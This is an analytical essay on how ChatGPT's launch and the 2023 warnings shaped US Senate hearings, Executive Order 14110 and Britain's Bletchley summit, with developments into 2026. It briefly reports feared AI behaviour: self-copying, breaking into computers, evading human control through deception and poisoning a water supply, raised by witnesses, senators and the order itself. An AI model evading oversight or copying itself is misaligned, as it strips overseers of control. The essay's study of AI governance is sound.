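His opening statement was very different this time. The Senate Judiciary Committee's second *Oversight of A.I.* transcript (2024) records him saying that the word he kept hearing from people at home and around the country was "scary", and that the image of a machine out of control, copying itself and perhaps creating pandemic viruses, held their attention. He spoke of "potentially even human extinction", a threat that many experts besides the day's witnesses had raised, and he may have had the statement of 30 May in mind. In May he had taken a sentence about humanity's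 survival as a remark about jobs, but he now described the dangers as "not just extinction but loss of jobs".

The witnesses went into more detail:

- Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described six months of work with biosecurity experts on whether AI could help people misuse biology. Some steps in making biological weapons require knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks. Current models could supply some of it, incompletely and unreliably, and Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would supply all of it within two to three years.
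- Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks whom systems like ChatGPT had surprised, now thought human-level AI could be a few years or decades away. Regulation might cut the chance of a rogue AI by a factor of 100, he estimated, but could not remove it.
- Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked how people could keep power forever over entities more powerful than themselves. He wanted a mandatory kill switch for systems that copy themselves or break into other computers, and forced recalls for those that break the rules.

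Later Blumenthal, the chairman, imagined an AI that decided by itself to make a virus or poison Washington's water supply. The other senators showed less interest in such scenarios. In the first two rounds of questions, Hawley asked about Google's stake in Anthropic, the supply of chips if China invaded Taiwan, and the low pay of Kenyan workers who had screened violent and sexual material for ChatGPT. Klobuchar asked about fake political videos and telephone scams, and Blackburn about privacy and musicians' incomes. Even Blumenthal's first question was about elections. Catastrophic risk had become a main subject for Blumenthal and the witnesses, but the other senators largely kept to the concerns they had raised in May.

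The change also depended on who testified. In May the subcommittee had heard from two companies and a sceptic who thought artificial general intelligence might be fifty years away. In July all three witnesses took the loss of control over AI seriously, and Blumenthal said their written testimony reinforced the public's nightmares. He traced some of those nightmares to his own performance in May, which he said had "deeply frightened a lot of people". If he was right, ChatGPT contributed indirectly to the later talk of catastrophe, because he had used it to alarm people who then told him they were frightened.

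The emphasis had faded by 12 September, when the subcommittee discussed a legislative framework that Blumenthal and Hawley had just produced. It proposed licences for high-risk AI development, an independent oversight body, transparency rules and legal liability. Neither senator mentioned extinction in his opening statement, as reproduced by Miller (2023) in *Transcript*. Blumenthal again called mass unemployment his nightmare. William Dally, chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia, dismissed uncontrollable general intelligence as "science fiction". Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, supported licences and an agency, and wanted emergency brakes on any AI that ran critical infrastructure.

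### The reasons senators gave

Three senators made opening statements in May and three in July. (Graham declined his turn in May, to general gratitude.) They gave these reasons for acting:

| Senator and month | ChatGPT or generative AI | Newer models | Warnings | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal, May | Used ChatGPT to write his opening | Named GPT-4 alongside ChatGPT | Industry leaders, on jobs | A failure Congress must not repeat |
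| Hawley, May | Had "burst into public consciousness" within a year | Others under development, none named | None | Not mentioned |
| Durbin, May | Not named | Code from a sketch on a napkin | Experts who thought AI a change in kind | Child abuse online, neglected for almost two decades |
| Blumenthal, July | Recalled the ChatGPT text and cloned voice | Speed of progress, no model named | Experts, on extinction | A delay Congress must not repeat |
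| Hawley, July | The "urgency" of generative AI | None | None | The same companies, and no action |
| Klobuchar, July | Not named | None | None | Section 230 and harm to children |

Social media comes up in five of the six statements, more than any other topic, and ChatGPT or generative AI comes up in four. Researchers' warnings of catastrophe are prominent only in Blumenthal's July statement.

Members of Congress said almost nothing about GPT-4's greater ability. Blumenthal mentioned GPT-4 alongside ChatGPT as if they were the same thing. Durbin's mention of a napkin drawing turned into code probably reflects GPT-4's ability, because the task requires a model that accepts images. The jump in ability may still have mattered, since a senator who tried ChatGPT in May could have been using GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and would have said "ChatGPT" in both cases.

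Hawley's statement in May is the most direct evidence about the timing. He said that a year earlier "we couldn't have had this hearing", because the public was not yet aware of the technology. This is not literally true, since Congress held a hearing on AI in 2016, but interest had now spread beyond the subcommittee. Four of the thirteen senators who attended were not members of it. Hawley's emphasis on public awareness suggests that ChatGPT's launch explains the attention better than the jump in capability does, though warnings about AI had also been in the news for weeks and may have raised awareness too.

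These public remarks show what politicians thought would persuade an audience. ChatGPT was a convenient example because voters had heard of it, and attacking social media companies was safe in both parties. A senator shaken by a private conversation about extinction might still have preferred to talk about jobs in public. It is harder for members to fake how they spend their time, and the crowded briefings are consistent with real interest. They are weaker evidence of which of the year's events caused that interest.

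### Private meetings and Schumer's forums

In May, before he testified, Altman held private meetings and a dinner for members of Congress, where he amused them by having ChatGPT write a speech for the chamber floor, Gulf News reported. At the hearing, Blumenthal thanked the companies for meeting senators privately and "helping to guide what we're going to do", and Booker praised Altman's values, which he knew from their conversations.

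Sarah West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thought the hearing's friendly tone showed how effective the dinner had been. The dinner may have helped, but Altman was also agreeing with senators who expected executives to resist them. His influence is hard to separate from the effect of ChatGPT's launch. A co-founder OpenAI sent to the Senate in 2016 drew little attention, but when its chief executive came in 2023, his hosts had heard of ChatGPT and could watch it work over dinner.

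Senators also received classified briefings on AI. Blumenthal, who sat on the Armed Services Committee as well, said that these had "abounded", but he did not say when they began or what they covered, so it is unclear how much they mattered.

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, ran the largest effort to educate the Senate. By June his office had met almost 100 outside experts, among them Smith, Elon Musk and several critics of AI. His AI Insight Forums, where senators heard from invited guests behind closed doors, began on 13 September, the day after the subcommittee's third hearing. Miller noted that Smith and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, were on the first guest list. Schumer had held nine forums by early December. One was about risk and doomsday scenarios, but most dealt with subjects such as jobs, elections, privacy and copyright.

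### What Congress enacted

Blumenthal told the September hearing that he hoped for legislation by the end of the year, but Congress passed no general law on AI in 2023. It did not create a licensing scheme or a new agency, and a bill by Blumenthal and Hawley to deny AI companies the protection of Section 230 did not become law. The annual defence act, which President Biden signed in December, included some provisions on AI, mostly about the military's use of it.

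Members' interest in AI, whatever its causes, was enough to fill hearing rooms within six months of ChatGPT's launch but not to get a bill through both chambers within thirteen. Durbin had partly predicted this in May, when he said the Senate was built to slow things down and Congress was not designed for rapid technological change. The executive branch, however, could act without a vote in Congress.

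## From an Oval Office demonstration to the executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's launch. It was about 20,000 words long and gave federal agencies a long list of tasks, many with deadlines. Several officials who worked on the order have described what prompted it, and the best-known episode in their accounts is a demonstration of ChatGPT in the Oval Office.

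### The demonstration

Arati Prabhakar, Biden's chief science adviser and head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, described the demonstration to Steven Levy in a Wired interview published in May 2024 and reproduced in the newsletter Ben's Bites. Her team wanted a subject that Biden would enjoy. He had recently given Bruce Springsteen the National Medal of Arts and joked about a lawsuit between Springsteen's home state, New Jersey, and his own, Delaware. So they asked ChatGPT to explain the case to a first grader, then write a Supreme Court brief, then turn the case into a Springsteen song. They also generated a picture of Biden's dog, Commander, behind the Oval Office desk. Biden said he couldn't believe the technology could do that.

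A CNN report from June 2023, much closer to the event, gives broadly the same account. According to Diamond, in *From ChatGPT to executive orders*, an aide typed the prompts, though Quartz's later retelling of the Wired interview has Biden putting the questions to ChatGPT himself. Diamond writes that the meeting also covered AI's effects on cybersecurity and jobs. Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, and his deputy Bruce Reed also attended. At the end Biden reminded them that AI should be a top priority, but Diamond adds that this had been clear inside the West Wing for weeks. So the demonstration probably did not put AI on the White House agenda, though it may have made the president more interested in the subject.

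The two accounts disagree about the date of the demonstration. Levy puts it in March, while Diamond puts it in early April, "weeks" after the medal ceremony. The ceremony took place on 21 March, a week after GPT-4's release. In *Remarks on Presenting the National Medal of Arts*, Biden (2023) told Springsteen that Delaware owned the river up to the high-water mark in New Jersey. Press reports collected by the American Presidency Project (2023) show that the ceremony ended at 5.33 pm and that the White House called an end to the day's public business 18 minutes later. The demonstration therefore very probably took place on 22 March, the day the pause letter appeared, or later.

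By then ChatGPT, GPT-4 and possibly the first of the spring's warnings could have influenced the White House. Neither account names the model the aides used or mentions anyone comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5. The aides could have used GPT-4 with a paid subscription, and the legal brief might have shown its advantage over the older model. But GPT-3.5 could also explain a court case in simple words and write a passable song.

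The Oval Office demonstration is good evidence that ChatGPT's launch contributed to the surge in government attention, because the aides chose a product that anyone could use, and Biden was impressed that a computer could do these things at all. It may also be evidence that the jump in AI capabilities contributed, but only the date of the demonstration supports that.

### What Prabhakar claimed

In his introduction to the interview, Levy writes that the order "all happened because ChatGPT had stunned the world". That is his opinion, and Prabhakar's own claims are narrower. She said Biden already knew about AI and that the demonstration gave him direct experience of it. When Levy asked which issues engaged the president most after the demonstration, she replied that the main change "in that period" was his "sense of urgency".

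Prabhakar's answer concerns timing more than content, and much else happened during the period she credits. Levy also mentions human extinction among the possible dangers that had to be explained to Biden. Prabhakar did not include it in her list of the risks behind the order: deception and fraud, safety and security, civil rights, privacy, jobs and intellectual property.

She came closer to crediting ChatGPT a few weeks later, in a podcast transcribed in Hendrix (2024), *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director*. She said AI was already in people's lives, but chatbots and image generators had put it "right smack in front of us", and it became a significant priority for Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris. She was describing a whole class of products, of which ChatGPT was the most famous.

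Other people had already given ChatGPT more of the credit. A member of the National AI Advisory Committee told Diamond in June 2023 that the federal government had had a "wake-up call" since ChatGPT's rapid rise, and that the member's answers would have been very different six months before. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had worked in Prabhakar's office, thought ChatGPT had spread specialists' fear to the public, and that Congress and the White House then "went into high gear". He had left the White House in the summer of 2022, before the launch, so this was an informed outsider's view. Diamond concluded that interest in ChatGPT had moved AI "from the margins to a central priority".

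### Reed, Zients and the failure over social media

Reed led the work on the order, and his account gives more weight to old grievances against technology companies. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a profile based partly on two interviews with him, describes his meeting in the spring of 2023 with Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, and two of Harris's colleagues at the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit Reed had helped set up in 2018. The visitors told him that tools like ChatGPT would soon be able to find holes in computer code instantly and copy a voice from three seconds of speech. Harris argued that society had already lost one battle with AI, over social media.

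Reed said the meeting strengthened his existing belief that generative AI would disrupt American life. By then Biden and Zients had put him in charge of AI strategy. The warning he heard at the meeting worked partly because he had used, or at least heard of, ChatGPT, and partly because he had distrusted technology companies for years. He had helped write California's 2018 privacy law and had co-written an essay calling for the repeal of Section 230, which senators kept attacking in their hearings.

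AI had been among Reed's concerns from the start of the administration, but not prominently. When he first met Tim Wu, the new competition adviser, in early 2021, he handwrote a list of the technology issues he wanted to work on, and AI came last. The order may mean little, but it fits Diamond's description of AI as a marginal subject before ChatGPT.

The profile gives another reason for the White House to act, unrelated to chatbots. A federal privacy bill failed in Congress in 2022, reinforcing the idea that Congress couldn't keep pace with the internet. Technology policy moved towards the White House, which could act alone. This helps explain why the main American response was an executive order.

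Zients may also have sped up the work. He came from business and knew the technology sector, and one senior official described him to Diamond as an "accelerator". He became chief of staff in February 2023, just as ChatGPT was spreading, so his effect on the pace of work is hard to separate from ChatGPT's.

Reed told the Associated Press that Biden had been "impressed and alarmed" by fake images of himself and his dog, bad AI poetry and voice cloning (Fortune, 2023). Biden also saw the new Mission: Impossible film, which has a rogue AI as its villain, but it premiered on 12 July, when the order was already months in the making. Of the things that alarmed him, only the poetry could have come from ChatGPT, which at the time produced text, not images or voices. In these accounts, "ChatGPT" is often shorthand for several products that became popular within a year of each other.

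### From the April meeting to the July commitments

On 4 April Biden met his council of science and technology advisers to discuss AI. When a reporter asked whether AI was dangerous, he said that remained to be seen but that it "could be" (Fortune, 2023). AIP's *PCAST Briefs Biden on AI Risks and Opportunities* records that he also pointed to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights from the previous October. Five days earlier, Prabhakar had announced a resource centre to build on NIST's risk framework. In its first public response to the new interest in AI, the government mostly promoted work it had begun before ChatGPT's launch.

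In May, the White House invited Sam Altman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Biden dropped in and told them that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger". Officials asked the four men to come back within a month with ideas for rules. Reed's office then worked with the companies on a document setting out what they might accept.

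In July the White House announced the resulting voluntary commitments. The companies promised, among other things, to let third parties test their models before release. Some critics thought the commitments were too weak, and officials replied that this was what they could get in a month. The choice of guests probably influenced the content, since the developers of the most advanced models were bound to discuss how to test the next ones, while schools, publishers or employers would have discussed how people use chatbots.

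Biden also wanted to hear from people outside the industry. In June he met AI experts and academics in San Francisco and told them, "I have a lot to learn," according to a transcript from the American Presidency Project.

Senior officials were by then meeting two or three times a week, and they told Diamond to expect executive orders over the summer. Zients said the government had to "measure time in weeks". When Biden signed the order, PBS reported Zients's recollection that Biden had told his staff they could not move at "a normal government pace". The signing came at the end of October, later than officials had planned but fast for a document of this size, and the accounts agree that the speed was unusual.

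At a cabinet meeting that summer, members tried ChatGPT, and one asked whether it could make a bioweapon. It couldn't, but the question shows that at least one senior official associated the public chatbot with catastrophic danger.

### What the order continued

The opening of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) lists harms that irresponsible use of AI could worsen: fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and threats to national security. It cites the "rapid speed" at which AI's capabilities are advancing as the reason to act now. It does not mention extinction or name any product.

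Much of the order continued earlier policy. In its section on civil rights, Biden promised to build on the Blueprint, NIST's framework and an order on racial equity that he had signed in February 2023. He signed that order after ChatGPT's launch, but its title, "Further Advancing Racial Equity", indicates that it continued older work. On fraud and consumer protection, the order mostly directed agencies to enforce existing law. Prabhakar likewise told Levy that fraud was already illegal. Guidance on agencies' own use of AI was also on the way by June, when Diamond called it "long-awaited".

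Other parts of the order adapted old work to new products. NIST had to write a generative AI companion to its existing framework. The Commerce Department had to report within 240 days on ways to label, watermark and detect material made by AI, and then write guidance. These provisions address the worries that Biden and Reed described about fake pictures and cloned voices, and they would probably have been less prominent without the popular image and text generators of 2022.

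### Reporting, and tests for biological and cyber danger

The provisions on the most capable models are much harder to trace to everyday use of a chatbot. The order calls these models "dual-use foundation models". To qualify, a model must have been trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and be useful in many contexts. It must also perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it does, at tasks that seriously threaten security. The order gives three examples:

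- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
- evading human control through deception.

Companies developing such models, or intending to, had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the models from theft and how the models did in "red-team" tests, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Until NIST wrote guidance for the tests, companies had to report any results on biological weapons, software flaws, attempts to influence events and the possibility of a model copying itself. The order used the Defense Production Act to make this reporting compulsory, whereas the July commitments had been voluntary. It did not require a licence of the kind Altman had proposed to the Senate.

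The government could not know in advance which models would have these abilities, so the order used computing power as a temporary stand-in. The reporting rules applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetic steps). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the limit was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations a second. Running at full speed, such a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

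Altman had suggested the same two kinds of threshold to Senator Ossoff in May, but his testimony may not have been the source. He also met White House officials that month, and others had similar ideas.

A separate section on biology gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to assess how AI could help people make weapons of mass destruction and to recommend rules. It also required the government to create a system for screening orders of synthetic DNA, and agencies that fund life-science research had to make their grantees buy from suppliers who followed it.

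Someone who used ChatGPT in 2023 to write an essay or plan a holiday would have had little reason to think of any of this. The order also required the Department of Energy to build tests that could assess "near-term extrapolations" of AI's abilities. GPT-4's jump in capability explains these provisions better than ChatGPT's launch does, because it made rapid progress easier to believe in. But the drafters relied on the companies, national security officials and outside groups to tell them where that progress might lead. Reed said the White House was "just as worried about what scammers can do" as about home-made bioweapons, and the order's breadth supports his claim.

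ChatGPT's launch explains the timing of the executive order fairly well. It probably also explains much of the order's scale, since guidance for agencies and some action on discrimination would likely have come without it. The launch explains the rules on synthetic content only in combination with image and voice generators, and it explains the reporting rules poorly.

### Revocation, and what outlived the order

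President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes. Three days later he signed another order revoking many of the Biden administration's AI efforts, according to Schwartz's *Trump's AI Agenda Collides With Reality*. By then agencies had been given almost fifteen months to carry out the first order, and even the tasks with 270-day deadlines had been due in July 2024.

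One institution survived under Trump, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Prabhakar told Hendrix that the order had instructed NIST to start it as the AI Safety Institute, which would work out how to measure whether advanced AI was safe. On 5 May 2026 the centre announced voluntary agreements with several leading developers to examine their models before release, according to a note by the consultancy EY. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) identifies the developers as Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

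Trump followed this on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, which encourages developers to give the government access to advanced models for 30 days before release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts had said 90 days, and attributes the order to growing fears of catastrophic cyberattacks using AI. The Congressional Research Service finds some of the order's tasks similar to those in Biden's, though Trump's order relies on voluntary oversight and does not require licensing.

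Trump had campaigned against Biden's approach, but three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, his administration returned to testing the most capable models because of what newer models could do. This suggests that Washington would eventually have adopted that part of the 2023 order as models became more capable, even if ChatGPT had not made AI famous first.

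## How the British government came to hold the Bletchley summit

Interest in AI grew over many months in Washington, so it is hard to tie to any one event, but the British government changed course within weeks. On 29 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, it published a white paper (a statement of intended policy) that gave existential risk almost no space, which suggests that the launch alone had not made ministers worry about extinction. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, issued a joint statement with the heads of three AI companies that mentioned "existential threats", and in June he announced an international summit on AI safety.

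### British policy before ChatGPT

Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman trace Britain's preference for light regulation of AI back to 2016 in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025). They write for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation that promoted the regulation of frontier AI in 2023, so they are not neutral about the later turn towards safety. But much of the history they recount is on the public record.

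In 2018 a House of Lords committee found many hopes and fears about AI "out of kilter with reality" and thought the real risks were far more mundane than superintelligent machines. It also proposed that Britain host a global summit in London on the ethical use of AI by the end of 2019. Prime Minister Boris Johnson warned the United Nations about "pink-eyed terminators" in 2019, but no policy followed. The 2021 National AI Strategy dealt mainly with bias, transparency and jobs, though a section at the end proposed future work on catastrophic risks. In July 2022 the UK government said it would ask regulators to focus on high-risk concerns rather than "hypothetical" ones.

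Before ChatGPT's launch, British officials had heard of catastrophic AI risk and of the idea of an AI summit, but nobody in government had proposed a summit about catastrophic risk.

### The white paper of 29 March

The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) set out five principles, including safety, fairness and transparency, and left existing regulators to apply them without a new law. Its examples of risk included deepfake pornography, biased credit scoring, disinformation and a chatbot that recommends a dangerous activity. In a box about a proposed central team to track risks across the economy, it listed existential risk, alongside biosecurity, as an example of a "high impact but low probability" risk. In the next sentence, the government explained that a pro-innovation approach means tolerating some risk.

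The drafters knew about ChatGPT. Four footnotes cite articles about it or its makers, two of them on its usefulness to hackers. One section covers foundation models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, and a case study covers large language models. The government promised to watch these models closely but concluded that regulation specific to them would be "premature" and might stifle innovation.

In the same case study, the government suggested monitoring the computing power that developers use to train language models, possibly with a legal duty to report models above a certain size. President Biden's executive order created a similar duty seven months later. The drafters cited evidence submitted to a government review in 2022 by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank concerned with extreme risks. The advocacy had thus contributed an idea to British policy before the public warnings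 of 2023, even though ministers did not yet share the fear behind it.

### Was the white paper too early to show an effect?

The white paper would be a poor test if officials had finished it before events could influence them. Its main decisions came from the July 2022 paper, and the consultation on that paper closed on 26 September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's launch. Officials also can't easily reopen a white paper's central policy in the last few weeks, because departments have to agree on it.

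But officials were still changing the text in March. They cited a review of digital regulation by Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, published that month, and a promise in the March Budget. So they had had time to learn about ChatGPT, consider similar models and advise ministers to wait. ChatGPT's launch may have prompted the section on language models, although some respondents to the 2022 consultation had already suggested making the developers of foundation models legally responsible for them.

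Ministers also kept to this position after a second consultation and the Bletchley summit. In February 2024, according to Ritchie and colleagues, the government accepted that binding rules for the most capable models would probably be necessary one day, but proposed none. Its reluctance to regulate in March 2023 was therefore probably a considered view rather than a leftover from an old draft.

The objection is much stronger for GPT-4 and the pause letter, which came out 15 and 7 days before the white paper. That was too little time for either to change government policy.

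| Event | Before the white paper (29 March)? | Before the joint statement (24 May)? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's launch | Yes, by 17 weeks | Yes, by 25 weeks |
| GPT-4 | Yes, by 15 days | Yes, by 10 weeks |
| Pause letter | Yes, by 7 days | Yes, by 9 weeks |
| Hogarth's essay | No | Yes, by several weeks |
| Hinton's departure from Google | No | Yes, by 23 days |
| Extinction statement | No | No, it followed 6 days later |

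### From the white paper to Downing Street

Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor with a stake in Anthropic and several other AI companies, had signed the pause letter. In April he published an essay in the Financial Times about the race to build "God-like AI", which he said could make humanity obsolete or destroy it. He asked policymakers and developers to slow the race down. The essay appeared when public excitement about ChatGPT was at its height, which must have helped it find readers. In June the government put Hogarth in charge of its AI taskforce.

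Damian Collins, a Conservative MP, also mentioned the pause letter in a debate on a data protection bill and argued that companies should have to show that their systems were safe. In the Lords, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones complained that the white paper amounted to "toothless exhortation". On 1 May, Hinton, a British-born scientist whose work much of the industry depended on, added his own warning.

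Mhairi Aitken, an AI ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, said in September 2023 that arguments about existential risk had been on the fringes of credible discussion, and that this had changed dramatically in six months. She regretted the change, so she had no reason to flatter the people behind it. By her account, the change began around March, well after ChatGPT's launch.

On 24 May Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Their joint statement, published by the UK government as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), says they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Existential threats come last in that list, and the joint statement doesn't show who raised them. The statement also presents the white paper as the right response to a fast-moving technology, but three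 days later the Daily Mail's *Sunak and Google plot way to keep an eye on AI* (2023) reported that Sunak thought the white paper was already out of date. The article also said that his own MPs were pressing him to host a yearly international summit on AI, and that he had since met Sundar Pichai, the head of Google.

The company heads may have wanted a summit too. Ritchie and colleagues write that in May all three told Sunak how severe existential risk was and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. Their source is a 2024 press report, and the official statement mentions only that Britain was "well placed to lead the international discussion". According to the New Statesman (2026), Hassabis briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat. The article gives no month, so this may have been the same meeting.

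ChatGPT's launch probably helped Altman get his meeting with Sunak, as it had helped him in Congress. Hassabis did not need that help because he ran Britain's best-known AI company. The two men's warnings to Sunak about extinction were a separate influence from the chatbot, and either man could have given a similar warning if OpenAI had never released it.

The extinction statement is often named as a trigger for Sunak's change of mind. Verdict, a technology news site, attributes the "hasty reversal" to the statement and to discussions among the G7 countries. The statement appeared on 30 May, so it cannot explain the wording of 24 May, but it may have influenced the announcement of the summit. After the statement appeared, Sunak said the government was looking "very carefully" at the risk. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers in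 June as panicking about the statement while only beginning to consider how to respond to chatbots.

British policy on existential risk, then, did not change in the first 17 weeks after ChatGPT's launch, but it did in the next eight. This change is easier to explain if ChatGPT made ministers pay attention to AI and the spring's public and private warnings then made them fear extinction. The launch alone may have taken half a year to affect policy, but a delayed reaction to it would more likely have produced rules about cheating, fraud or copyright. Here too, the dates are not enough to separate GPT-4's effect from the pause letter's.

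### A perceived crisis

Cheung (2025) concludes in *Generative AI, generating crisis* that Britain shifted its approach to governing AI in response to a perceived crisis, in which people framed AI as a threat to humanity. Her policy analysis focuses on how people define a problem and which responses that definition makes reasonable. In her view, the power to set the agenda on digital matters is becoming a distinct form of power.

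Cheung traces the crisis to the release of prominent generative models in late 2022 and early 2023. That period includes the releases of both ChatGPT and GPT-4, so her explanation does not separate the effect of ChatGPT's launch from that of GPT-4's greater capability. Her emphasis on perception still gives the warnings a large role, because a model's release becomes a crisis only if enough people describe it as one. This type of analysis is good at explaining the summit's content, such as why it dealt with catastrophic harm and not discrimination, but is less suited to showing what Sunak would have done if the same warnings had come without a famous chatbot.

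In *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest*, Cheung (2024) wrote that extinction made "attention-grabbing headlines" and asked governments not to neglect more ordinary harms to public life. Ulnicane gives ChatGPT's launch a more direct role and traces the controversies about governing generative AI to it.

### What Sunak stood to gain

Some of Sunak's reasons for wanting a summit had little to do with the dangers of AI. In her foreword to the white paper, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, presented the freedom to write AI rules as a benefit of leaving the European Union. The government had promised since 2021 to make Britain "a global AI superpower". Ritchie and colleagues point out that Britain lacked America's influence over the industry, the EU's market and China's economic weight. Hosting a summit was one of the few ways it could still lead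 on AI.

Before Sunak visited Washington in June, he was widely expected to pitch Britain to President Biden as a hub for AI regulation, with rules less "draconian" than the EU's but stricter than America's. Sanchez-Graells (2023), in *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation*, doubted that anyone could call the British approach strict after the white paper, and thought the pitch had met with limited success.

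Sunak may also have been thinking of his legacy. He had become prime minister in October 2022 without winning a general election, and had to hold one by January 2025. A summit would give him an achievement without a vote in Parliament or any cost to industry. This is a reasonable guess based on his situation.

These ambitions explain why Sunak chose to hold a summit better than they explain why it was about safety. Theresa May and Johnson had also wanted Britain to lead on AI, and the March white paper stressed the same ambition but was mostly about innovation. Because the ambition stayed the same, it cannot account for the shift towards safety between March and June. It does help to explain why Sunak pursued safety much further abroad than at home, where he still proposed no law.

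### The taskforce and effective altruism

The government announced its Foundation Model Taskforce before it published the white paper, and later gave it an initial £100 million. At first the taskforce was meant to give Britain its own capability in foundation models and encourage their use, with safety as one of several aims. Its operating model came from the taskforce that had bought COVID-19 vaccines. After Hogarth took over in June, safety became its main focus, and by September it was called the Frontier AI Taskforce. Hogarth said he worried most about AI that could design new viruses or carry out cyberattacks.

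Several of the taskforce's advisers and partners had ties to effective altruism, a movement that began at Oxford University with the question of how charitable money could do the most good. Part of the movement came to see the destruction of humanity by AI as one of the most pressing problems. Donors linked to it had funded three of the four partner organisations the taskforce announced in September, including the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement, and ARC Evals, which tested whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. David Krueger, a Cambridge professor who joined as a researcher, had received a million-dollar grant from Open Philanthropy, a major donor to such causes, and described himself as "EA-adjacent". The advisers also included Yoshua Bengio and people from national security who had no obvious connection to the movement.

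Matt Clifford, who advised the taskforce and represented Sunak in the summit preparations, spoke at an effective altruism conference in London in June. He said that most people in policy did not know the arguments about AI risk, and encouraged attendees who cared about it to work in government for a while. He also warned that hyping the apocalypse was usually a poor way to persuade policymakers.

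The government disputed that effective altruism had influenced its AI policy. A spokesperson said Clifford was "not part of the core Effective Altruism movement". The government said it had consulted widely and wanted to secure AI's benefits as well as manage its risks.

The denial is hard to accept in full, because people close to the movement helped to run the taskforce and advised on AI policy. In July, GovAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published a paper on regulating frontier AI with staff from DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, and the Centre presented it to Sunak's advisers in Downing Street. In September the government announced that the summit would be only about frontier AI. But the timing limits how much the movement's influence can explain. Hogarth's appointment and the taskforce's partnerships came after the meeting of 24 May, so they may have shaped the summit's agenda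 without causing the original change. Existential-risk think tanks had also petitioned the government for years, and one of their supporters, Haydn Belfield of Cambridge, doubted that they had become any better at it.

A grant is also weak evidence of influence. A government that suddenly wanted people to test models for catastrophic dangers would have found many of them in organisations these donors supported, because few others had paid for such work. Critics such as Aitken still objected to the result, fearing that bias, privacy and copyright would get less attention and that a focus on future models would give the companies building them too much say.

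### The summit

Sunak's language became more alarming as the summit approached. Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, reported on 19 October that he wanted other countries to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". A week later he spoke at the Royal Society about humanity "losing control of AI completely" to a superintelligence, with extinction as a possible result. Heale (2023), in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, suggested nicknaming him "Dr Doom". Yet in the same speech Sunak said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not fully understand. But he thought governments should test the most capable models, because companies could not be trusted to mark "their own homework".

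The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers had used some of the first electronic computers during the Second World War. Some Conservative MPs opposed inviting China, but Sunak's team thought an agreement would mean far less without it, and a Chinese delegation came. The Bletchley Declaration had 29 signatories, including China, the United States and the EU. It highlighted the risks of frontier AI in areas such as cyberattacks and biotechnology. It also warned of possible catastrophic harm, as Sunak had wanted, but imposed no obligations on companies.

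The summit had three other main results, according to Ritchie and colleagues. Governments and companies agreed to work together on testing models. Participants also commissioned an international report on the state of the science and agreed to hold further summits. At about the same time, Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind. Its job was to examine advanced models so that rapid progress would not take Britain, or humanity, by surprise.

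Peter Kyle, Labour's technology spokesman, called Sunak an "inaction man" for warning of a threat to people's way of life and then declining to legislate. Warnings about AI had persuaded Sunak to talk about extinction and fund research on it, but had hardly changed what the government thought it should require of companies.

### The results by 2026

The consensus in the declaration did not last. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, China declined to sign the main declaration, although the Chinese company Zhipu AI joined OpenAI, Google and others in promising to adopt safety frameworks for their most capable models. In Paris in February 2025, China signed, but Britain and the United States refused. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes the refusal as a sign that Britain was turning away from AI safety and towards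 the new American administration's priorities.

The scientific report has outlasted the agreement among governments that produced it. Bengio chaired the report, and a first version appeared in time for the Seoul summit. The full report followed in January 2025, and a second edition in early 2026.

The Labour government, which came to power in July 2024, kept the institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute has tested models for chemical, biological and cyber risks, for their ability to manipulate people and for their effects on society, according to Opinio Juris, and has helped to lead an international network of similar bodies. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said he would have expected such an institute to go badly wrong, but found that it worked as fast as a start-up. It was still testing frontier models in 2026.

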